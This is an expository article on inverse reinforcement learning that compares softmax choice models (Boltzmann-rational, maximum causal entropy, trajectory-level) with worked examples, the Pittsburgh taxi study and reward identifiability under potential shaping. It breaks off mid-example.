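# Inferring reward functions from observed behaviour under Bayesian and softmax choice models

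## The problem of inferring a reward from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number scoring each outcome, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives some examples of the inverse problem. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher uses physicians' treatment decisions to infer which risks they are willing to take, and an engineer records expert pilots flying a helicopter. In each case the data record situations and choices, but not the reward.

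The logs of behaviour can be very large. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project as the largest published application they know of. The project's researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes they recommended were 16 to 24 percent better on their measure of route quality.

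The agent under observation is the demonstrator, though many papers say "expert", a word that suggests more skill than the theory needs.

### States, actions and values

Most work on the problem describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

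A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may name one action for each state, or give each action a probability. The value function of a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows that policy for ever. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

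Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions a′. Q* appears on both sides of the equation, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an initial guess converges to that solution.

Suppose an animal moves between a bare patch and a berry patch. Each step is worth 1 in the berry patch and 0 in the bare patch. The animal can stay or try to cross, and each attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.75. Let the discount factor γ be 0.8. Staying in the berry patch forever is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. From the bare patch, the best plan is to keep trying to cross. Its value V satisfies V = 0.8 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × V), so V is 3.75. The four Q-values follow.

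| State | Q* of staying | Q* of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Bare patch | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Berry patch | 5.00 | 4.25 |

An optimal animal crosses from the bare patch and stays among the berries. Getting it wrong once, in either place, costs 0.75.

### Russell's statement of the problem

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as follows. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In an MDP, the states stand in for the sensory inputs and the transition probabilities for the model of the environment. The MDP version tends to omit the "variety of circumstances", since the observer usually watches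 one agent in one fixed environment.

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function. In reward learning, the observer is interested in the reward itself. For example, a biologist might study what an animal values, or a poker program might estimate its opponent's attitudes to money and risk. In apprenticeship learning, the observer infers the demonstrator's reward in order to find a policy that does well under it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of optimising the same reward on different hardware.

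Apprenticeship learning can succeed without the exact reward. An observer who concludes only that the animal likes berries can already act well on its behalf in these two patches. Now suppose that every attempt to cross starts to carry a penalty of 1. If a step among the berries gives a reward of 1, the animal should keep crossing, but if it gives 0.2, the animal should give up and stay in the bare patch. Both rewards produce the same behaviour before the change, so the observer needs to know how much the animal values berries to predict what it will do afterwards.

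Economists care about reward learning because it can help them predict how people would respond to a policy that has not been tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the car market in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied little, so the study's economists could not see the effect of a lower tax directly in past data. They estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how people would buy and trade cars under other rates.

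Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the standard argument for inferring a reward instead of copying the behaviour, which is that a reward transfers better than a policy. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and the observer can compute a new policy from it. This is a good reason to want the true reward, but a weaker reason to trust whichever reward an algorithm returns.

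### Too many rewards fit

Assuming that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and looking for a reward that makes its behaviour optimal is not enough to identify its reward. A reward that is the same in every state always meets this condition, because every policy then earns the same amount and is therefore optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits the animal that crosses to the berries as well as it fits one that walks away from them.

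More data of the same kind will not help, because the reward remains undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Russell with this observation. Excluding constant rewards does not help much either. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small process in which the agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to any of three states. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the behaviour.

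Control engineers had faced the same problem in the 1960s. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He restricted the question to linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses, and showed that a stable control law is then optimal for some loss exactly when a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means the feedback has to reduce the effect of variations in the system's components.

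A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied Kalman's question to human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They asked what criteria people optimise when they steer a machine by hand. They warned that without restrictions on the loss function, any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some loss. Their results were inconclusive.

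### Ng and Russell's linear program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first machine learning algorithms for this problem. It begins by describing every reward under which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) sets out the construction in full for a reward that depends only on the state.

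For a fixed demonstrator's policy π, the value function is linear in the unknown reward, because a value is a weighted sum of rewards. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks leads to an expected next-state value at least as high as any other action would. This gives one linear inequality on the reward for each state and each alternative action. In the two-patch example, if the animal crosses from the bare patch and stays in the berry patch, the inequalities reduce to r(berry) ≥ r(bare), which half of all possible rewards satisfy.

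To pick one of them, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The first favours rewards under which the observed policy wins by a wide margin, so for each state they take the gap in expected next-state value between the chosen action and the next-best one, and add up the gaps. The second favours simple rewards, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. With c for the weight on the penalty, the program is:

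maximise Σ (gap in state s) − c Σ |r(s)|, subject to the optimality inequalities and |r(s)| ≤ r_max

Without the bound r_max, the program could have no finite answer, since doubling every reward doubles every gap. The program is linear or nearly so, and standard software solves it quickly. Zhu and colleagues tried it on a 16-by-16 grid, with the complete optimal policy as input, and solved it in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same up to scale), and the best action under it matched the true best action in 94 percent of the states. Since the inequalities require the demonstrated policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, the other 6 percent should be states where several actions tie.

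For the two patches, the gaps in the program add up to 1.875 × (r(berry) − r(bare)). If r_max is 1 and c is below 1.875, the program assigns +1 to berries and −1 to the bare patch. With the same settings, an observer who knows beforehand that rewards cannot be negative gets 1 and 0, which are the true rewards. If c is above 1.875, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the rewards are zero everywhere. So the animal's behaviour determines which patch is better, but the reward values depend on the observer's own settings. Ng and Russell acknowledged this and described their two preferences as heuristics.

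### One mistake

So far we have assumed that the animal always acts optimally. Suppose instead that the log contains 100 observations of it in the bare patch, and that it tried to cross 99 times and stayed once. If every action in the log is optimal, the 99 crossings require r(berry) ≥ r(bare) and the single stay requires r(bare) ≥ r(berry). Only constant rewards satisfy both. One lapse has therefore ruled out every reward under which staying is worse than crossing, including the true one. The constant rewards that remain make both actions equally good, so they don't explain why the animal almost always tried to cross.

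Zhu and colleagues warn that when demonstrations are recorded trajectories, the program is likely to return zero everywhere if the behaviour conflicts with optimality. To avoid this, they cut the recording into segments, each with its own subgoal, and fit a separate reward to each. This suits an animal whose goals change during the recording, but an animal that has one goal and sometimes makes mistakes would still violate the inequalities within a segment.

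Economists met the same obstacle when they began estimating people's preferences instead of only summarising their behaviour, a programme that goes back to the Cowles Foundation in the 1940s. Rawat and Rust call its central problem "statistical degeneracy". An optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state, yet in any real data set different people in the same observed state do different things. A model that gives those choices probability zero cannot be fitted to them. Economists addressed this by assuming that each person also sees something the observer does not, such as a passing mood or a private cost, which shifts the appeal of each option. The person's choices can then be optimal and still look random to the observer. Daniel McFadden built this idea into a model of one-off choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. It often makes no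 difference to the inference whether an apparent mistake was a real one or a response to something the observer could not see.

### Letting the frequency of choices count

What the observer needs, then, is a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each action under each possible reward. Given such a rule, Bayes' rule does the inference. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood of a candidate is the probability that the choice model gives to the observed actions if that candidate is the true reward. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate in the light of the data:

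P(reward | actions) = P(actions | reward) × P(reward) / P(actions)

If the demonstrator's choice depends only on its current state, the likelihood of a log is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. Ramachandran and Amir make this assumption and state that their observer does not need the demonstrator to be infallible.

Suppose the observer considers three possible rewards for the animal. The animal would cross from the bare patch half the time under a constant reward, 60 percent of the time under a weak taste for berries, and 90 percent under a strong taste. The observer gives all three equal prior probability, then watches the animal make ten choices in the bare patch.

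| Candidate reward | Posterior after 9 crossings in 10 | Posterior after 6 crossings in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2% | 44% |
| Weak taste for berries | 9% | 54% |
| Strong taste for berries | 89% | 2% |

The one lapse in the first log does not rule out any reward function. It slightly lowers the probability of a strong preference, but the nine crossings more than make up for that. A constant reward was compatible with any behaviour under perfect optimality, but here it predicts an even split, so nine crossings out of ten are strong evidence against it.

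The animal in the second log crosses six times in ten, so it probably likes berries only a little, if at all. An observer who assumed perfect optimality would have reached the same useless answer from both logs, since each contains at least one crossing and one stay. Under a choice model in which errors are rarer when they lose more reward, the error rate measures how much the demonstrator stands to lose, which is the information the observer lacked once crossing carried a penalty.

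All of this depends on the assumed figures of 50, 60 and 90 percent. A real observer has to compute them from each candidate reward, usually with a softmax rule, under which the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values.

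## Three softmax models of choice

The simplest rule of this kind applies the softmax to the optimal Q-values:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s. In this model, called the Boltzmann-rational model, the inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow values. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

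For the animal in the bare patch, crossing is worth 0.75 more than staying, so it crosses 68 percent of the time if β is 1 and 90 percent of the time if β is 3. If β is 3 but a step among the berries is worth only 0.18, it crosses 60 percent of the time. The strong and weak tastes in the earlier table therefore correspond to berry rewards of about 1 and 0.18, provided the observer knows that β is 3.

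Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in 2007, in what Rawat and Rust consider the first IRL method with a softmax likelihood. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adapts the rule to a demonstrator that is still learning, by applying the softmax to the demonstrator's current Q-value estimates and assuming that these approach the true values over time.

Oddly, though, a Boltzmann-rational agent ignores its own future errors when it values its options. It uses Q*, the value of an action if the agent behaves perfectly from the next step onwards, even though its later choices will be as prone to error as its current one.

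### A bonus for randomness

The maximum causal entropy model removes this mismatch by making the value of the future depend on the same randomness. It replaces the ordinary Bellman equation with the soft Bellman equation, which has two parts:

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

The sum in the first line is over next states and the sum in the second is over actions. Where the ordinary equation takes a maximum over actions, this one takes a log-sum-exp, which is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (1/β) log n when there are n actions. The choice probabilities are a softmax over Q_soft, which simplifies to:

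π(a | s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the principle for settings where information arrives one step at a time. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a policy in state s it is H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and log n if it is equally likely to take each of n actions. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of the agent's choices, each given what the agent has seen so far, and leaves out the randomness of the environment.

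The soft Bellman equation follows if the agent earns a bonus for entropy. Suppose that in every state it receives λH on top of its ordinary reward, where λ = 1/β. Write Q_a for the total value of action a, including everything that comes later. The agent then picks probabilities q_a to maximise

Σ q_a Q_a − λ Σ q_a log q_a

Raising q_a changes this total at the rate Q_a − λ log q_a − λ. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. So Q_a − λ log q_a equals some constant V for all actions, and q_a = exp(β(Q_a − V)). Since the probabilities sum to 1, V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_a). V is also the maximum of the total, because the total is the average of Q_a − λ log q_a over actions. Using this V as the value of each next state gives the soft Bellman equation.

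Kang shows that each pass through the soft equation shrinks the error in an initial guess to at most γ times its previous size, so the equation has a single solution, as the ordinary one does. As β goes to infinity, the soft values approach the ordinary ones.

In the two patches, the new model changes the values but not the behaviour. With β at 1, the soft value is 5.68 for the bare patch and 6.93 for the berry patch, up from 3.75 and 5. The animal's choice is equally uncertain in both patches, so the entropy bonus adds the same amount to each value. The difference between the patches stays at 1.25, and the animal crosses 68 percent of the time under either model.

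### Private shocks

Economists reached the same equations in the 1980s without supposing that anyone values randomness. In Rust's dynamic discrete choice model, the private mood or cost that shifts the appeal of action a is a shock ε(a), and the person takes the action with the largest Q_a + ε(a). The shocks are independent across actions and over time, and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero. The chance that a shock is below x is

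exp(−exp(−βx − 0.577))

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, included to make the mean zero.

This distribution has a convenient property. The chance that every Q_a + ε(a) is below x is the product of the separate chances, and multiplying these double exponentials gives another one:

exp(−exp(−βx − 0.577) × Σ exp(βQ_a))

The value of the best option follows the original Gumbel distribution shifted up by (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_a), so its average is V_soft. The same log-sum-exp arises here from a model in which the person always takes the best option.

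If Q_a rises by a tiny amount, the payoff of the best option rises by the same amount when a is the best option, and otherwise doesn't change. So the derivative of V_soft with respect to Q_a is the probability that the person chooses a. Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives exp(βQ_a) / Σ exp(βQ_a′), which is the softmax again.

Both derivations give the same values and choice probabilities. Kang states this as a theorem and concludes that no one can distinguish the two accounts from a log of states and actions. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, every value shifts by the same constant and the choice probabilities don't change.

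In the economists' version, the entropy bonus equals the average private payoff that the observer cannot see. When a person takes action a, the shock to its payoff averages −λ log π(a | s). For example, someone who takes an action they choose only one time in ten must usually have a good private reason, worth 2.3λ on average. Averaging over all the actions gives λH, which is the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust prefer this reading because they see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policies. They also mention an alternative by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of learning about the options, but that model covers only a single choice.

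According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers added the bonus in 1991 as a practical trick to stop programs from settling on one action too early, and theoretical justifications came decades later. The survey also notes that economists already called V_soft the inclusive value or Emax. When γ is 0, future rewards have no effect and the model reduces to McFadden's logit model of one-off choices, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes.

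### One fork too many

The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models assign different probabilities to actions when one action leads to more choices later than another. Let β be 1, with no discounting. Action L gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action R gives no reward but leads to a second state with two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All three possible paths have a total reward of 1.

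| | Softmax over optimal Q | Softmax over soft Q |
|---|---|---|
| Value of L | 1 | 1 |
| Value of R | 1 | 1 + log 2 = 1.69 |
| Probability of R | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of the path through L | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of each path through R | 1/4 | 1/3 |

In the economists' interpretation, R is worth more because the person expects that one of the two options in the second state will happen to suit them better on the day they reach it. A Boltzmann-rational agent gives R no extra value for this reason.

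Suppose that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model but the observer assumes the Boltzmann-rational one. The observer sees the demonstrator choose R two thirds of the time. Odds of two to one correspond to a value gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the observer concludes that the paths through R each have a reward 0.69 higher than L, when the true gap is zero. Conversely, if a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses R half the time, an observer who assumes soft values will conclude that the paths through R each have a reward of only 0.31. In both cases, more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong rewards.

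For a general β the phantom gap is (log 2)/β, so it matters less for demonstrators who rarely stray from the best action. The gap grows slowly with the number of later options. Ten equal actions available after R would produce a gap of 2.3 at β = 1.

### Whole paths

The trajectory-level maximum entropy model does not start from single actions at all. It gives each complete path a probability:

P(path) = (1/Z) × exp(β × total reward) × product of the transition probabilities

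Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this rule from an imitation problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a distribution over paths whose averages for certain features, such as miles driven on motorways, matched the demonstrator's. Many distributions meet this condition, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it favours no path more than the features require.

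This model is the same as the maximum causal entropy model when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. Under maximum causal entropy, the log probability of an action is β(Q_soft − V_soft), and here Q_soft is the reward plus the next state's V_soft. Summing these log probabilities along a path cancels the soft values of the intermediate states, leaving β times the difference between the path's total reward and the starting state's soft value. Paths from the same start with equal total reward therefore have equal probability, as in the fork above. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that also covers discounting by giving later choices less weight in the likelihood, which then no longer sums to 1 over all paths.

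Cao and colleagues also argue that the trajectory model implicitly makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)), and hence that many IRL methods treat the demonstrator as myopic. The fork can be used to test this claim. The immediate reward is 1 for L and 0 for R, so a myopic agent with β = 1 would choose R only 27 percent of the time, but the trajectory model gives R a probability of 2/3. The formula does contain a factor exp(r) for each step, but Z sums over whole paths, so future rewards affect the first choice.

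So the remark is wrong for deterministic problems, where even according to an appendix to the same paper, the trajectory model agrees with an entropy-regularised agent. The appendix also makes a narrower, sounder point. If an observer fits the trajectory model to an entropy-regularised agent in a stochastic world, every state can have the same value under the inferred reward. Planning ahead would then make no difference, even though the demonstrator did plan ahead.

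### Luck and choice

The trajectory and causal models make different predictions when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent with β = 1 can choose a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2. Both options have an expected reward of 1, so the maximum causal entropy model gives the gamble a probability of 1/2. In the trajectory model, the sure reward has weight e, or about 2.72. The gamble has weight 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e², or about 4.19, so its probability is about 0.61.

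The model assigns a probability of 0.53 to winning the gamble. No policy could achieve this, since even an agent that always gambled would win only half the time. The model multiplies each path's probability by the exponential of its reward, as though the agent could partly influence the gamble's outcome by choice, so an observer who uses it will mistake luck for choice. If the demonstrator takes each option half the time and the observer knows the gamble's prizes, the observer will infer that the sure reward is worth 1.43.

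The error is much worse if the losing prize is −100 instead of 0. The trajectory model still gives the gamble a probability of 0.58, because the losing path contributes almost nothing to the sum in either case. Under the causal model the probability is practically zero. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, in which an agent can take a safe route or a short cut with a 50% chance of a −100 reward. They trace the problem to the entropy of whole paths, which includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results.

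Ziebart and colleagues offered the formula only as an approximation for settings where outcomes are partly random, assuming that chance has a limited effect on behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for driving, where a left turn nearly always takes the driver left. For gambling, investment or medicine, the causal model is the better choice.

| Model | What the softmax applies to | Some works that use it |
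|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Optimal Q-values in each state | Ramachandran and Amir; *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* |
| Maximum causal entropy | Soft Q-values in each state | Ziebart and colleagues (2010); Cao and colleagues; Kang; the economists who follow Rust |
| Trajectory-level maximum entropy | Total rewards of whole paths | Ziebart and colleagues (2008) |

The literature doesn't use these names consistently, so readers have to check the formula to see which model a paper uses. *LESS is More* (2020) uses "Boltzmann rationality" for a softmax over whole trajectories, while Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses it for a softmax over soft Q-values.

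### Ziebart's objection and the Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues argued in 2008 that models which apply a softmax to Q* one state at a time have a defect that researchers in language processing call label bias. Their example has three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Such a model gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, as in the fork above. The percentages change on the return trip, although the roads are the same. They also pointed out that the policy with the highest reward need not be the most probable one under such a model.

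Ziebart et al. (2008) tested the models on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They matched the traces, which covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, to a road network with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding about 30 percent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end points.

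| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over Q*, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over Q*, cheapest route under the learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Trajectory-level maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

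Maximum margin planning, an older method, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats the alternatives by a clear margin. The trajectory model did best on every measure, and its lead was statistically significant. Rawat and Rust say it correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of paths, but the 79 percent figure is the average share of route distance it predicted correctly. The model got at least 90 percent of the route right on 53 percent of trips.

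The trajectory model had a small lead over the softmax on Q*, about one percentage point of distance. Its lead in log probability was larger, and means that the real route was nearly three times as likely under the trajectory model, in the geometric average. Part of this gap may arise because Ziebart and colleagues fitted their own model over a fixed class of reasonably good paths rather than all paths. The experiment also could not test the trajectory model against the causal one, because they treated the road network as deterministic. The experiment is now mostly of historical importance, given the scale of later work such as the Google Maps project.

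Label bias may not be a defect in every case, either. Three equally good paths should have equal probability only if they are three separate options. If the two routes that share a stretch differ only in which side of a small park they pass, probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent seem the better prediction.

### Why a softmax at all

Any rule that makes better actions more likely would let an observer learn from mistakes. The main argument for the softmax in particular goes back to a 1959 book by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Luce proposed that the relative probability of two options should not depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may lower both probabilities but should leave their ratio at two to one. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

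Many other rules violate it. Pitis gives the example of Thompson sampling, a popular method in which an agent samples a value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest sampled value. Suppose action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and b is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. If these are the only two actions, the agent picks a three times as often as b. If we add a third action that is certainly worth 3, the agent picks a only twice as often as b.

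If the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference d between their values, we can write it as ψ(d). For actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd), which give the softmax. The argument requires at least three actions. With two, as in the animal's patches, any rule based on the value difference satisfies IIA.

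Pitis cites a matching result for private shocks. Yellott proved in 1977 that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed shocks, IIA holds exactly when the shocks are Gumbel. An economist who assumes Gumbel shocks to simplify the formulas therefore also assumes IIA.

Luce's axiom concerns a single choice and does not tell an agent how to value a state in which it will choose later. Pitis's contribution is a set of axioms that yield the softmax and the soft Bellman equation together. The difficulty is that standard expected utility theory values a lottery at the average of its outcomes. An agent that randomises over its own actions should then value a state at Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), and the soft value is higher than this by λH. Pitis gets around it by separating chance from choice. The usual axioms of expected utility apply to random events in the environment, and a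 different set applies where the agent itself chooses:

- **Policy IIA:** the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- **Value IIA:** the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- **Monotonicity:** better actions are more likely, and improving an option never makes a state less valuable.

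For a finite, discounted MDP with at least three actions, Pitis proves that these conditions hold exactly when the agent follows a softmax over soft Q-values for some positive β. The entropy bonus therefore follows from the conditions, whereas the derivation earlier in this section assumed it.

The argument depends mainly on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. With β = 1, removing one of two equally good actions from a state lowers the state's value under the soft model by log 2, or 0.69. Removing one of three equally good actions lowers it by log 1.5, or 0.41. The probability of choosing the removed action was also smaller in the second case, 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the exact relation is π = 1 − exp(−β × loss). The Boltzmann-rational agent has the same choice probabilities, but it values a state at its best option, so it loses nothing in either case. It satisfies Policy IIA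 in every state but violates Value IIA.

So a defender of the Boltzmann-rational model can accept all of Luce's conditions and reject the extra axiom. Accepting that axiom requires believing that having two equally good options is better than having one. Pitis assumes this on the grounds that an agent that chooses for itself can still change its mind. The axioms are also meant as advice on how an agent should choose, so the theorem gives no evidence about how people or animals actually choose, which is what an observer needs to know.

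### Near-duplicates

IIA is least plausible when some of the options are almost the same. In the classic example, which goes back to a 1960 objection by the economist Gérard Debreu, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus, the softmax gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. The probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the new bus differs from the red one only in colour.

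In a modern version from Pitis, a language model chooses among 11 responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another and one of which makes a different point. A softmax puts 91 percent of the probability on the paraphrases. An observer who assumes a softmax makes the opposite error and overvalues the different response. If the demonstrator cares about the point and not the wording, and makes each of the two points half the time, the different response turns up ten times as often as any single paraphrase. With β = 1, the observer will conclude that it is worth 2.3 more.

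This is hard to avoid with continuous movements, since any path has countless slight variations. *LESS is More* describes a person who can reach a goal by going left or right, with one equally good trajectory on each side. Adding two similar trajectories on the right cuts the predicted probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25. The paper proposes a model that corrects for similarity between trajectories. In simulations where the true reward was known, this model inferred rewards more accurately.

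In sequential problems, duplicates distort the three models' predictions to different degrees. They affect a Boltzmann-rational agent only in the state where they appear. Under soft values, duplicates also raise the value of every earlier action that leads towards them. If the two paths behind R in the fork are near-duplicates, the probability of 2/3 for R is an instance of the red bus problem, and the Boltzmann-rational answer of 1/2 is the sensible one.

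One way economists fix this is with the nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978. It sorts the actions into groups called nests, and applies one softmax within each nest and another between nests. The softmax between nests can have a lower inverse temperature than the one within, so that similar actions mainly take probability from each other. If the inverse temperature between nests is a tenth of the one within, the ten paraphrases together receive 56 percent instead of 91.

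Route-choice researchers have applied the idea to paths. The nested recursive logit models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) let the scale of the shocks vary between road links. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) instead subtracts a penalty that depends on the options at each junction along the route. In the fork, a penalty of log 2 on the second state would bring R back to 1/2.

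To use any of these repairs, the observer has to decide which options count as similar. Choices from one fixed set of actions cannot show this, because a plain softmax can match any positive probabilities if the observer can adjust the values freely. Pitis suggests checking whether the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes when other actions are added or removed, which requires watching the demonstrator in more than one situation.

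## What choice probabilities reveal about the reward

Suppose the observer has unlimited data from one environment, and so knows the exact probability π(a | s) of every action in every state. Even if the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the entropy weight λ = 1/β, and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly, more than one reward function could have produced this policy.

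### One reward for every value function

In this model, λ times the log probability of an action equals its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state. Write v for the soft value function, and E[v(s′)] for its average over the next states that follow action a in state s. The soft Q-value is r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)], so rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The policy determines the first term, but the observer has no data on v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function of the state. For each v, the formula gives exactly one reward under which the demonstrator follows π and has v as its soft value.

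There cannot be more than one such reward, because the formula follows from the model. To check that the formula always works, pick any v, define r by the formula, and put it into the soft Bellman equation. The Q-value of action a is then λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and the value of the state is

λ log Σ exp([λ log π(a | s) + v(s)] / λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

since the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value, and the softmax over these Q-values is π.

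Even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves one degree of freedom in the reward for each state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides k − 1 independent numbers in each state, because the probabilities sum to one, so n numbers remain free. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries, the policy provides 300 independent numbers, and 100 degrees of freedom remain.

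Economists knew this nearly two decades earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out the extent to which choices leave payoffs undetermined in dynamic discrete choice models, and Kang credits the result to them.

### Potential shaping

Take two rewards that fit the same policy, and let Φ be the difference between their value functions. The term λ log π cancels, so the rewards differ by

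Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Adding a term of this form to a reward is potential shaping. It works like a loan. The agent receives Φ(s) now and pays back the discounted value of Φ(s′), but on arriving in s′ it receives Φ(s′) again. Along a whole path the payments add up to

Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = Φ(s₀)

The total depends on the agent's starting state, not its actions. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case in which Φ equals c/(1 − γ) in every state.

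Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions for problems with a fixed end time. They add another ambiguity, since the reward can take any value in situations that never arise.

Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount from a given start, so all the rewards that fit π rank policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the reward only in the environment where it was learned. A perfectly optimal demonstrator's behaviour reveals less about the reward. They show that two rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

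### A switch that stops working

The ambiguity does matter when the environment changes. Consider two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always do what their names suggest. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1. The demonstrator stays with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2.

Setting v to 0 in both states gives one reward function that fits, called A. Setting v to 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 gives another, called B. Under B, staying in state 1 has a reward of log 0.8 + 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.12.

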